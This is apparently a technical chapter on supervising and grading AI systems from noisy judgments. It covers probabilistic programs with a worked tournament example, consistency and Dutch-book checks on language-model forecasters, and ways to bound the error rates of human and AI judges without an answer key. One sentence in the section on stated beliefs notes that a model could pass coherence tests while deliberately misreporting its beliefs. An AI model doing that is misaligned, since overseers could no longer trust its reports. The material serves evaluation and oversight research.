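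### Comparisons of fact and of taste

Transitivity is a hard constraint when a comparison concerns one measurable quantity, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two programs runs faster. Every cycle then contains at least one wrong answer. Other factual comparisons can form a cycle even when every answer is right. For example, chess program A could reliably beat B, B could reliably beat C, and C could reliably beat A. The three would then have no order of strength, although a knockout tournament between them would still have one champion.

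When people compare answers by overall quality, transitivity is at most a soft constraint. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out comparisons that form cycles before training, and acknowledges that this may discard valid preferences if they are truly cyclic. A supervisor can often avoid the problem by asking about one quality at a time and combining the results with fixed weights. In the example above, equal weights turn the cycle into a three-way tie. But the supervisor has to choose the weights, and no comparison can show that they are right.

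A cycle that comes from random error will usually disappear or change direction when other people answer the same questions. A cycle that persists may come from a shared error or from preferences that really are cyclic.

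## Tournament rules and probabilistic programs

A knockout tournament has one champion, whether or not its teams have a true order of strength. Its rules also connect different kinds of facts, since each match has one winner and only a team that won its semifinal can win the title. Reconciliation handles rules about sums and transitivity handles rules about order, but a probabilistic program can handle any rule that someone can write as code. The code describes how the facts and the judgments could have arisen, and a computer uses it to infer the facts from the judgments.

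### The three parts of a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program works backward from an observed output to the inputs that could have produced it, whereas an ordinary program computes an output from its inputs. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Captcha, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. The programmer writes code that picks random letters and draws them with distortions. Given a real Captcha, the computer works out which letters probably produced it. If the distortion makes a B look like an R, the result gives some probability to each.

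In supervision, the observed output is the judge's answers and the unknown input is what really happened. The program has three parts:

- The prior gives the probability of each possible course of events, or "world", before anyone has judged anything.
- The rules give every impossible world a probability of zero.
- The judge model gives the probability of the judge's answers in each world, which statisticians call the likelihood.

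By Bayes's rule, the posterior probability of a world, meaning its probability given the answers, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, or zero if the world breaks a rule.

Many of these languages express rules as scores that the program adds to the logarithm of a world's probability. *Coarse-to-Fine Sequential Monte Carlo for Probabilistic Programs* (2015) explains that a hard constraint is the special case in which the score is 0 for worlds that obey the rule and minus infinity for the others. A soft constraint uses a finite penalty, such as −2.3, which makes a world about ten times less likely.

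### Four teams and eight answers

Suppose A plays B and C plays D in the semifinals, and the winners meet in the final. A supervisor asks a judge whether each team won its semifinal and whether it won the title. The judge answers each question correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

```
# Prior: every fact is a coin flip
for team in A, B, C, D:
    semi[team]  = flip(0.5)
    title[team] = flip(0.5)

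# Rules: discard impossible worlds
require exactly one of semi[A], semi[B]
require exactly one of semi[C], semi[D]
require exactly one of title[A], title[B], title[C], title[D]
require semi[team] wherever title[team] is true

# Judge model: each answer is right 70% of the time
for each of the eight facts:
    multiply the world's probability by 0.7 if the judge's
    answer matches the fact, and by 0.3 if it does not

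return the probabilities of semi[A] and title[A]
```

The eight answers can form 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Only eight are legal, because the tournament has three matches with two possible winners each. Under the rules, these eight patterns are equally likely.

The judge says that A and B both won their semifinals, that C won and D did not, and that only A won the title. A and B played each other in the semifinal, so at least one answer is wrong. The two answers about that match favor neither team, so on those answers alone, A's chance of having won it is 50%.

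We can solve the program by hand by counting how many of the judge's answers would be wrong in each legal world. If k are wrong, the likelihood is 0.7⁸⁻ᵏ × 0.3ᵏ, so two extra mistakes make a world (3/7)² ≈ 0.184 times as likely. Dividing the likelihoods by their total gives the last column.

| First semifinal | Second semifinal | Champion | Wrong answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | 1 | 54.5% |
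| A | C | C | 3 | 10.0% |
| A | D | A | 3 | 10.0% |
| A | D | D | 5 | 1.8% |
| B | C | B | 3 | 10.0% |
| B | C | C | 3 | 10.0% |
| B | D | B | 5 | 1.8% |
| B | D | D | 5 | 1.8% |

Adding up the rows gives A a 76% chance of having won its semifinal and a 64% chance of having won the title. The answers about the title improve the semifinal estimate. If A won the title, it must have beaten B, which contributes 64%. There is also a 24% chance that the champion came from the other semifinal. In that case A and B are equally likely to have won theirs, which contributes the remaining 12%.

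These figures depend on how accurate the supervisor assumes the judge is. The same answers would give A only a 43% chance of the title if the judge is right 60% of the time, but a 96% chance if the judge is right 90% of the time. The figures also assume that the judge answers each question independently. If the judge deduces that A won its semifinal from the belief that A won the title, the program counts one opinion as two.

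If the errors are independent, all eight answers are right only 5.8% of the time. Discarding answer sheets that break the tournament rules leaves 8.5% of them, and 68% of those are entirely right. The program instead uses every sheet, and its most probable bracket is right 38% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 34% achieved by asking one direct question about each of the three matches. Using all eight questions to ask about the matches directly, two of them three times and the other twice, would raise this to 43% if the repeated answers were also independent.

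### Two ways the program can fail

Suppose the judge gives the same answers but says that no team won the title. The rules reveal at least two mistakes, since the first semifinal now has two winners and the tournament has no champion. But four legal brackets are each two changes away from the answers, and A's chance of having beaten B is back to exactly 50%. C is now the most likely champion, at 42%, while A and B are at 25% each. The program detects the errors but does not repair them, and its probabilities show how much remains uncertain.

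The supervisor can use those probabilities to choose the next question. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), a program picks the question whose answer has the largest expected effect on the probabilities. In a simulated shopping task, this method found the customer's preferred product more often than prompting a language model to ask questions. In the tournament, where all answers are equally reliable, the best question is the one whose true answer is most uncertain, so the supervisor should ask again about the match between A and B. One more independent answer would move the probability from 50% to 70%.

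The second failure is worse because it leaves no sign of an error. Suppose A beat B, C beat D and A won the final, but the judge confuses A with B throughout. The judge then reports that B and C won their semifinals and that B won the final. Swapping A and B turns every legal bracket into another legal bracket, so checking the rules cannot reveal the mistake. The program gives B an 80% chance of being champion and A, the real champion, less than 3%. It is more confident here than in the first example, where the answers broke a rule.

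A more careful model of the judge helps only a little. If the supervisor allows a 10% chance that the judge has mixed up the two teams, A's chance of the title rises to about 10%. The judge's answers cannot change the assumed 10%, because they are equally likely with and without a mix-up. To revise it, the supervisor would need outside evidence, such as a photograph of the trophy ceremony.

### Enumeration, sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

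The table above uses enumeration, which lists every possible world and adds up the probabilities. Enumeration gives exact answers, and *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) describes it as the default for problems with discrete outcomes in WebPPL, a small probabilistic language based on JavaScript. But a tournament with 64 teams has 63 matches and therefore 2⁶³ possible brackets, or about nine billion billion, which is too many to list.

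Sometimes the computer can avoid listing every possible bracket. Many brackets share the same first rounds, so it can work out the probabilities for each part of the draw once and reuse them. Any two teams can meet in only one match, so for 64 teams it has to consider just 2,016 pairings. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) uses this kind of shared structure.

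When a problem has no such structure, the computer has to sample. The simplest method, rejection sampling, runs the program many times with random choices and discards every run that breaks a rule or produces answers different from the judge's. The share of remaining runs in which A won the title estimates the probability that A won it.

Hard constraints can make this extremely slow. Because the pseudocode flips a coin for every fact, only one run in 32 produces a legal bracket. About one in 176 of the legal runs produces the judge's exact answers, so the computer keeps about one run in 5,600. With eight teams, one run in 131,072 would be legal, and with 16 teams, about one in 560 trillion.

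The programmer can avoid most of this waste by having the program pick a winner for each match instead of flipping a coin for each fact, so that it generates only legal brackets. Importance sampling removes the other source of waste. It keeps every bracket and weights it by how likely the judge's real answers would be if that bracket were true, instead of requiring simulated answers to match them.

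Another common approach starts from one legal world and changes it repeatedly. Changing one fact at a time does not work here, because any two legal brackets differ in at least two facts (their minimum distance), so changing one fact in a legal bracket always makes it illegal. The programmer can change several facts together, or soften the rules so that illegal worlds are very unlikely rather than impossible. *Venture* (2014), which presents a probabilistic programming system, similarly recommends programs that are "sufficiently stochastic", because strict deterministic rules may make it hard to find even a starting point.

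Sequential Monte Carlo processes the evidence in stages. It keeps a set of candidate worlds, called particles, and weights each by how well it fits the evidence so far. It then resamples, dropping unlikely particles and copying likely ones, before moving to the next stage.

In the four-team example, 1,000 particles each start with randomly chosen semifinal winners. The judge's semifinal answers make A and B equally likely to win their match, but make C 5.4 times as likely to win as D. After resampling, C wins its match in about 845 particles and D in 155, while A and B each win in about 500. The program then picks each particle's champion at random from its two finalists, so A is champion in about 250. The judge's title answers give each of these particles 5.4 times the weight of any other. A's share of the total weight is 250 × 5.44 / (250 × 5.44 + 750), or 64%, the same as by enumeration.

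Sequential Monte Carlo concentrates computation on promising worlds, but it can discard the right one too early. The result may then depend on the order of the evidence, which would not happen with exact inference. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use this property to model human thinking. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to conclude that the rule is "numbers around 30", and they stick to it even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which suggest multiples of three. Sequential Monte Carlo reproduced this effect when a language model proposed the hypotheses. A supervisor wants to avoid the effect, and can check for it by using more particles or feeding in the judgments in a different order.

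### Programs written or run by language models

Most supervisors lack the skills to write a probabilistic program, but several recent systems give part of the work to language models. Wong, Collins and colleagues (*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, 2025) had a language model write a new program for each of a series of sports stories. Domke (*Large Language Bayes*, 2025) had one write many programs for the same problem and weighted them by how well they fitted the data. Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (*PPDL*, 2026) introduced a programming language in which a series of calls to language models is a probabilistic program. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained models on the answers that probabilistic programs compute.

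None of these four projects tested whether people with noisy judgments could supervise an AI system in this way.

| System | Source of the rules | Source of the noisy information | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | A language model, from a description of the sport | Match results, which depend on athletes' varying effort | Human participants' judgments |
| Domke | A language model, from the user's description of the problem | The user's data, such as opinion polls | An unweighted average of the same programs |
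| Mandel, Baudart and colleagues | The developer of the workflow | Language models grading their own work | Known correct answers |
| Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues | A language model | Observations in stories that a language model invented | Program results, human judgments and known answers |

#### Sports stories

Wong and colleagues' stories described tug-of-war matches, canoe races and biathlons. Participants estimated how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win the next match. The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote WebPPL programs from the same stories. In one program, a pulled shoulder muscle reduced an athlete's strength by 30% in later matches.

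The first two experiments had 78 and 80 participants. The third had 20, and its stories included unexpected details that other people had made up, such as an energy drink or a lack of sleep. In all three, the programs' answers matched people's about as closely as different groups of people matched each other. When the same language model answered directly, it matched people less well, especially in the third experiment, although it did about as well as the programs on the biathlon. Wong and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single surprising result, while the programs weighed that result against all the others.

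This experiment measured similarity to people, who may be wrong. The stories also had no unreliable witnesses, since the programs took every reported result as true. The programs sometimes contained false rules. The language model often failed to express that an injury affects only later matches until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about time. The only check on a finished program was whether it ran and returned an answer, which cannot catch a false rule.

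#### Letting the data choose the rules

Domke handles bad programs by generating many and giving each a weight proportional to the probability it assigned to the observed data. In one test, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and the weather had matched the previous day's 17 times out of 21. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 programs to predict the next day, of which 960 worked. A plain average of their predictions gave a 57% chance of rain. The weighted average gave 79%, because nearly all the weight went to one program that modelled patterns lasting several days.

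The weighting clearly helped in a problem of locating gold in a rod, at least with 150 measurements, but only 71 of 16,384 programs worked. It had no obvious benefit in predicting city temperatures or in estimating a politician's popularity from three pollsters' figures. Of these problems, the polling one is the closest to combining noisy judges' answers.

Choosing the rule that best fits the data works poorly when the data are a few noisy judgments. Suppose the supervisor in the four-team example doesn't know the draw and considers all three possible pairings equally likely. The false pairing of A with D and B with C best fits the judge's first set of answers, in which A, B and C all won semifinals. Weighting the pairings by fit would give this one a probability of 41% and the true one 30%. Assuming the false pairing would also raise A's chance of the title from 64% to 80%. The draw therefore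 gives the supervisor information that this judge's answers don't contain.

In *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024) tested whether a language model's noisy estimates improve when they have to fit together. To estimate the price of a flat in Newark, for example, the model first listed related variables, such as location and number of beds, and then estimated probabilities for each variable and for pairs of them. The program then reconciled these estimates by looking for a single joint distribution close to all of them. On data about rentals, time use and social values, the resulting estimates were only about as accurate as those from asking the language model directly.

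#### Scoring the steps of a workflow

In PPDL, the developer writes the steps of a task and adds scores for intermediate results. A failed test can give a score of minus infinity, while a language model's judgment gives a softer score. The system then runs the workflow several times and weights the outcomes by their scores. In one example, the system wrote code for a formula five times. Three runs agreed on a wrong formula, so a majority vote would have chosen it, but the scores gave the single correct version a probability of 99.99%.

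Mandel, Baudart and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, with five runs for each. On a set of harder mathematics problems, weighting by scores beat majority voting for all six models, by 1 to 5 percentage points. On basic programming tasks, weighting by scores raised the small Granite 4 model from 70% to 81%, while majority voting did not help.

The scores came partly from the same model that had produced the answers, and using them sometimes made the results worse. On a harder programming benchmark, gpt-oss-20b solved 21% of problems in a single run, but only 8% when the scores were used to choose among five runs. At least one of the five was right on 40% of the problems, so wrong answers often scored higher than right ones.

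The results were more consistent when the final check was reliable. In another test, the same group had gpt-oss-120b write proofs for Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. With the same limit on generated text, repeated attempts in a single run solved 73 of 244 problems on average. Forty independent runs in parallel solved 88, and forty runs with sequential Monte Carlo solved 95. The last method used the number of errors in each failed proof to decide which attempts to continue. Every proof had to pass Rocq's check, so a misleading error count could waste effort but not cause the system to accept a false proof.

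#### Training on the programs' answers

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues had language models write 14,912 stories about sports, healthcare and other subjects, along with programs that computed probabilities for 59,633 questions about them. They trained two small models to reproduce those probabilities without running a program. On sports stories of a kind that did not appear in training, the R² between Llama-3-8B's answers and people's rose from 0.51 to 0.78, compared with 0.77 for Wong and colleagues' programs.

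The training also made the model's confidence more realistic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with known answers, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 to 11 percentage points. Its accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.0% to 61.2%.

Other results are harder to interpret because the programs defined the right answers. Measured against those answers, Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the untrained Llama-3-8B. Gemini may reason badly about uncertainty, or it may have made different but equally reasonable assumptions about the stories. If a program contains a false rule, a model trained on it will also learn the consequences of that rule. The researchers compared only some of the programs with independently written ones, and they call for better checks, including human audits.

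#### Designs closer to supervision

*Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (2020) is closer to the four-team example because its noisy judgments come from people. Several annotators of unknown skill label the same items. Rules, which come from a subject expert or from the physical nature of the task, require certain pairs of items to have the same label or different labels. The method infers the labels and the annotators' reliability together, without being given any correct labels. However, the paper is about labelling data, not supervising an AI system.

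In *FormalJudge* (2026), which is about overseeing AI agents, a language model makes many small judgments about what an agent has done, and a logic program combines them into a verdict. The logic program prevents mistakes in combining the judgments, but the verdict can still be wrong if one of the judgments is. If a verdict needs ten independent judgments to be right, and each is right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. A judge model like the one in the four-team program would carry that uncertainty through to the verdict, so the supervisor could see which cases to send to an expert.

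## Grading AI systems and judges without an answer key

A supervisor can also use constraints to estimate how often an AI system or its judges are wrong. The supervisor can check the system's answers against each other, and can work out by counting how many mistakes the judges must have made in total.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check asks a system several questions whose right answers must obey a known rule. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong. Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks in 2023. One of their rules is that a chess position without pawns is worth the same after the board is rotated or reflected, because the other pieces move the same way in every direction. They tested the chess engine Leela on random positions of this kind. They also found that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to his criminal record.

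A failed check proves that there is an error, but a system can pass and still be wrong. For example, an engine that rated every position as even would pass the rotation test.

### Linked questions for forecasters

The method suits forecasting because the right answers do not exist yet. Developers often test AI forecasters on past questions instead, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) warns that later information can leak into such tests in many ways.

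Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used GPT-4o to build sets of logically related questions from 242 questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 based on news articles. For example, from "Will the United States pass this law?" and "Will Canada adopt this policy?", GPT-4o could write a third question about whether both will happen. A language model scored possible combinations for relevance, to avoid pairing unrelated questions such as ones about SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another step rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation, since the consistency rule would not hold for them. The forecaster answered each question separately.

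Paleka and colleagues scored violations as a guaranteed betting profit. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it will not. A trader can change these probabilities, and for each one earns the logarithm of the new probability of what actually happens, minus the logarithm of the old one. The trader chooses the changes that maximise the profit in the worst case. If the forecaster gives F to the event and G to its negation, that profit is

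V = −2 log(√(F(1−G)) + √((1−F)G)).

Here the trader changes the probabilities to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns 0.010 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues counted any profit of at least 0.01 as a violation. The sum of the forecasts 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the trader earns 0.057 from them because the logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

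### Consistency as a predictor of accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters based on eight models from 2024. All the test questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a forecaster's consistency violations perfectly predicted its average squared error.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
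|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the negation check gave opposite results on the two sets. But choosing the best of ten checks after seeing the results exaggerates how well it will do next time, and there were few forecasters. More capable models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined.

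Paleka and colleagues then adjusted forecasts to make them more consistent. For each question, their program generated related questions, asked GPT-4o-mini to forecast all of them, and replaced the original forecast with the trader's adjusted probability. The resulting forecasts were more consistent on the rule used to adjust them, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

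The guaranteed profit is a total over all the linked questions, so an individual forecast can still get worse. If the event in the example happens, changing 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse, even though the pair improves. The adjustment may also leave some inconsistency. If three wordings of the same question get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the program reconciles each of the first two with the next wording, it produces about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

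### Finding every incoherence in a set of answers

A forecaster can pass a list of separate checks and still be incoherent in a way that none of them covers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points to a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that provides a complete test. A set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no combination of bets against it makes money in every possible outcome. If a computer searches all combinations and finds no guaranteed profit, the same answers will pass every other coherence test.

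*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this theorem to test 15 models. If a model gives event i the probability pᵢ, a bet of size bᵢ earns bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it does not. A negative bᵢ is a bet against the event. The computer chooses bets with a total size of at most 1 to maximise the profit in the worst outcome.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the next range, and 0.8167 for either. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. Betting one third on each of the narrow ranges and one third against the combined range earns a third of the difference, about 0.011, whatever happens.

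The profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any single probability. Reconciliation also looks for the nearest coherent set of forecasts, but measures distance by the squared changes.

Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked models about all 14 events that can be formed from them, each in a separate session. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The 15 models tested included the much newer GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so the most capable model was not the most coherent.

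More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation follows from the projection theorem, because incoherent forecasts contain squared error that reconciliation would remove regardless of the outcomes. The models also differed little in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed how much coherence depends on the way the questions are asked:

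- **All questions together.** When the model saw all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost disappeared.
- **Repetition.** Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The errors were mostly systematic.
- **Irrelevant remarks.** Incoherence increased when the request mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. It increased much more when the user guessed that the probability was around 70%.

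A model that sees all the questions together can make its answers add up, much as a judge can calculate profit by subtracting costs from revenue. A supervisor testing a model should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions.

### Stated beliefs, internal beliefs and actions

A model's statements may differ from what it represents internally. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examined the internal activity of 12 open models with probes, small classifiers trained to predict whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. The study measured the probabilities for pairs of statements about cities, medicines or word meanings, and for the conditional statement "Given the first, the second".

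No model was exactly coherent on more than 0.21% of the pairs in any subject. But the adjustment needed to make a pair's probabilities coherent was typically small, about 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. Some of this incoherence may come from the probes or from the chosen logic, in which a conditional statement counts as neither true nor false if its condition is false.

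In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared four language models' stated probabilities with their decisions. They gave each model descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate session, they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide.

If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision should add none. The decision did add information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. For example, among patients to whom a model assigned the same probability, those it diagnosed with the disease might be ill more often than those it did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for the other three models. This test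 needs the true diagnoses, so it cannot be used to grade a system without an answer key.

A second test does not need them. As the stated probability of disease rises, a model should shift towards decisions that make more sense for ill patients. Only one combination clearly violated this rule.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact. The models that acted most consistently with their stated beliefs were not necessarily the most coherent. A model could also pass all these tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

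Choices can also be inconsistent. Suppose a model spends its budget on basket A when it could have afforded B, and later buys B when A would have cost less. If the model always prefers more to less, no stable set of preferences explains both purchases. Andrews describes a score for the consistency of such choices, where 1 is perfect, and reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier experiment, higher than people in comparable tests. But the score measures only consistency, so a model with terrible preferences can still score well.

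### Counting the judges' errors

Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 programs as faulty or sound, and disagree on 40. On each of these 40, exactly one judge is wrong. The judges therefore made at least 40 errors between them, and one of them made at least 20.

If e₁ and e₂ are the numbers of errors and b is the number of programs that both judges got wrong, the number of disagreements is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

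Since b cannot be negative, e₁ + e₂ is at least d. Suppose a supervisor requires every judge to be right at least 85% of the time. Two judges who meet this requirement make at most 30 errors together, so if two judges disagree on more than 30 programs, at least one of them falls short. Frequent agreement doesn't show that both judges meet the requirement, because b can be large.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method lists every possible grade and removes those that contradict the judges' answers. A grade consists of three numbers: how many programs are faulty, how many of those the judge marked correctly, and how many of the sound ones the judge marked correctly. For 100 programs, there are 176,851 possible grades.

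If the judge marks 50 programs as faulty and 50 as sound, between 0 and 50 of the marks in each group may be correct, which leaves 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible grades. For a test with 1,000 questions, Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the number of possible grades falls from 167,668,501 to about 250,000.

The remaining grades still include every level of accuracy from 0% to 100%. A structural constraint can narrow this range. If the supervisor knows that exactly 30 of the 100 programs are faulty, because someone planted the faults, only 31 grades remain, one for each number of faulty programs the judge could have caught. The judge marked 50 programs as faulty, so at least 20 of its answers are wrong. In the worst case, all 50 of those programs are sound and the judge missed all 30 faulty ones, which makes 80 errors. The judge's accuracy is therefore between 20% and 80%.

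Without such outside knowledge, counting cannot distinguish good judges from bad ones. Reversing the answer key swaps each judge's right and wrong answers but leaves the answers themselves, and the disagreements between judges, unchanged. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore separates whether a grade is consistent, which anyone can check, from whether it is true, which can be checked only with the answer key.

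### Estimates from agreement and logical links

To get an estimate instead of a range, the supervisor has to assume something about the judges. One common assumption is that they err independently. If judges i and j have error rates eᵢ and eⱼ, they are then both wrong at a rate of eᵢeⱼ, and their agreement rate aᵢⱼ satisfies

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns. If the first and second judges agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, and each judge is right more often than wrong, their error rates must be 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively.

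Corrada-Emmanuel objects to this solution, which comes from earlier work by the computer scientist Emmanouil Platanios and colleagues. Judges can err independently on faulty programs and on sound ones without erring independently overall. Suppose half of the programs are faulty, and each of three judges misses 40% of the faulty ones but never rejects a sound one. Each judge then has an error rate of 20%. Any two judges are both wrong on 16% of the faulty programs, or 8% of all programs, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. They agree on 76% of programs, so the formula gives an error rate of about 14%, which is too low because all their errors are on faulty programs. Corrada-Emmanuel's alternative for three judges avoids this mistake by estimating their accuracy on faulty and sound programs separately, but it still requires their errors to be independent within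 each group.

Besides agreement, logical links between tasks also provide evidence about accuracy. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon, Mitchell and Horvitz, 2017) studies programs that sort items into related categories. Suppose one program identifies words that name cities, another identifies words that name animals, and no word in the collection names both. If both programs say yes to the same 60 words, they have made at least 60 errors between them, so at least one program has made 30 or more.

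To decide which program is more at fault, the method also compares their answers with those of other programs that judge the same categories. If several of them agree that a word names a city, the program that called it an animal probably made the mistake. The method treats both kinds of evidence as soft constraints and finds the error rates that fit them best. On four datasets, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. It assumes that programs that agree are more likely to be right, so a shared error can distort its estimates unless the error breaks a logical rule.

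### An AI judge with bounded error rates

Developers now often use one language model to judge another's answers, with a few expert labels as a check. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the AI judge's error rates to improve the resulting estimates.

Let θ be the share of answers that are failures, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of failures that it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable answers that it flags). The judge then flags a share

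q = θt + (1−θ)f

of all answers. A supervisor who knew t and f exactly could solve this for θ. For example, if t = 0.8, f = 0.1 and the judge flags 24% of answers, the failure rate is (0.24 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 20%.

In practice t and f are uncertain, so Shen and colleagues estimate all three quantities together. They choose the values that make the observed labels most probable, by maximising

n₁₁ log(θt) + n₁₀ log(θ(1−t)) + n₀₁ log((1−θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1−θ)(1−f)) + m₁ log q + m₀ log(1−q).

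The first four terms cover the answers that an expert has labelled. The first index is 1 if the expert calls the answer a failure, and the second is 1 if the AI judge flags it, so n₁₀ counts the failures that the judge missed. The last two terms cover the much larger set that only the AI judge has labelled; it flagged m₁ of these and passed m₀. The constraint is that t and f must each stay within a given interval.

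Suppose an expert labels 100 answers and finds 20 failures. The AI judge flagged 16 of those failures and 8 of the 80 acceptable answers. From these counts, Shen and colleagues' method computes 75% credible intervals of about 0.67 to 0.87 for t, the share of failures the judge flags, and 0.07 to 0.15 for f, the share of acceptable answers it flags. If the judge flags 27% of another 10,000 answers, the best fit has a failure rate of 21.8%. Its values of t and f already fall inside their intervals, so the constraints don't change the estimate.

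If the judge instead flagged 35% of the 10,000, the best unconstrained fit would have f at about 0.16. The method keeps f at 0.15 and counts more of the flags as real failures, which raises the estimated failure rate from 26.7% to about 27.5%. The constraints therefore matter mainly when a small set of expert labels happens to be unrepresentative.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot replies. It reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not constrain the judge. A stratified version, which groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately for each group, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

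Wrong limits cause an error that more data cannot remove. In the example with a failure rate of 20%, suppose the supervisor fixes the false-positive rate f at 0.05 when it is really 0.1. With unlimited AI judgments, the estimate converges to (0.24 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 25%. Fixing the true-positive rate t at 0.75 instead of 0.8 would cause a smaller error, giving an estimate of 21.5%. The false-positive rate matters more when failures are rare because most answers are acceptable. Slightly wrong limits can still be better than none when there are few expert labels, since they make the estimate less variable, but the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate as labels are added.

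In the current version of the method, these limits come from the same expert labels that enter the likelihood, so they add no independent knowledge about the judge and are not structural constraints in the strict sense. A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues' theory covers fixed values of t and f, not intervals learned from the data.

### What knowing the judge would be worth

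A supervisor may only need to show that a system's failure rate is below a certain limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of the judge to design a test that controls the risk of approving a system whose failure rate is too high. The test becomes stricter when the judge's error rates are more uncertain.

The table applies their formula to a failure rate limit of 25%, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving a system exactly at that limit. It uses 100 expert labels, including 20 failures, and 10,000 AI judgments. The last column gives the highest estimated failure rate at which the system passes.

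| AI judge | Judge's error rates | Estimate needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| None, expert labels only | | Below 17.9% |
| t = 0.8, f = 0.1 | Estimated from the 100 labels | Below 17.0% |
| t = 0.8, f = 0.1 | Known exactly | Below 24.0% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | Estimated from the 100 labels | Below 20.1% |
| t = 0.9, f = 0.05 | Known exactly | Below 24.1% |

With the weaker judge, the test is stricter than one that uses only the expert labels. If the supervisor knew that judge's error rates exactly, the same judgments would be far more useful. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap", and found that every practical method they tested fell short of a test given the true rates. More AI judgments would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 expert labels. Increasing the AI judgments from 10,000 to a million would raise the weaker judge's threshold only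 from 17.0% to 17.1%.

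## Training a model on constraints and weak labels

A developer who can measure how badly a model's answers break a rule can also train the model to break it less. Because the rule applies to every input, the model can learn from examples that nobody has graded. But training rewards anything that satisfies the rule, including degenerate solutions such as giving the same output for every input.

### From a constraint to a training signal

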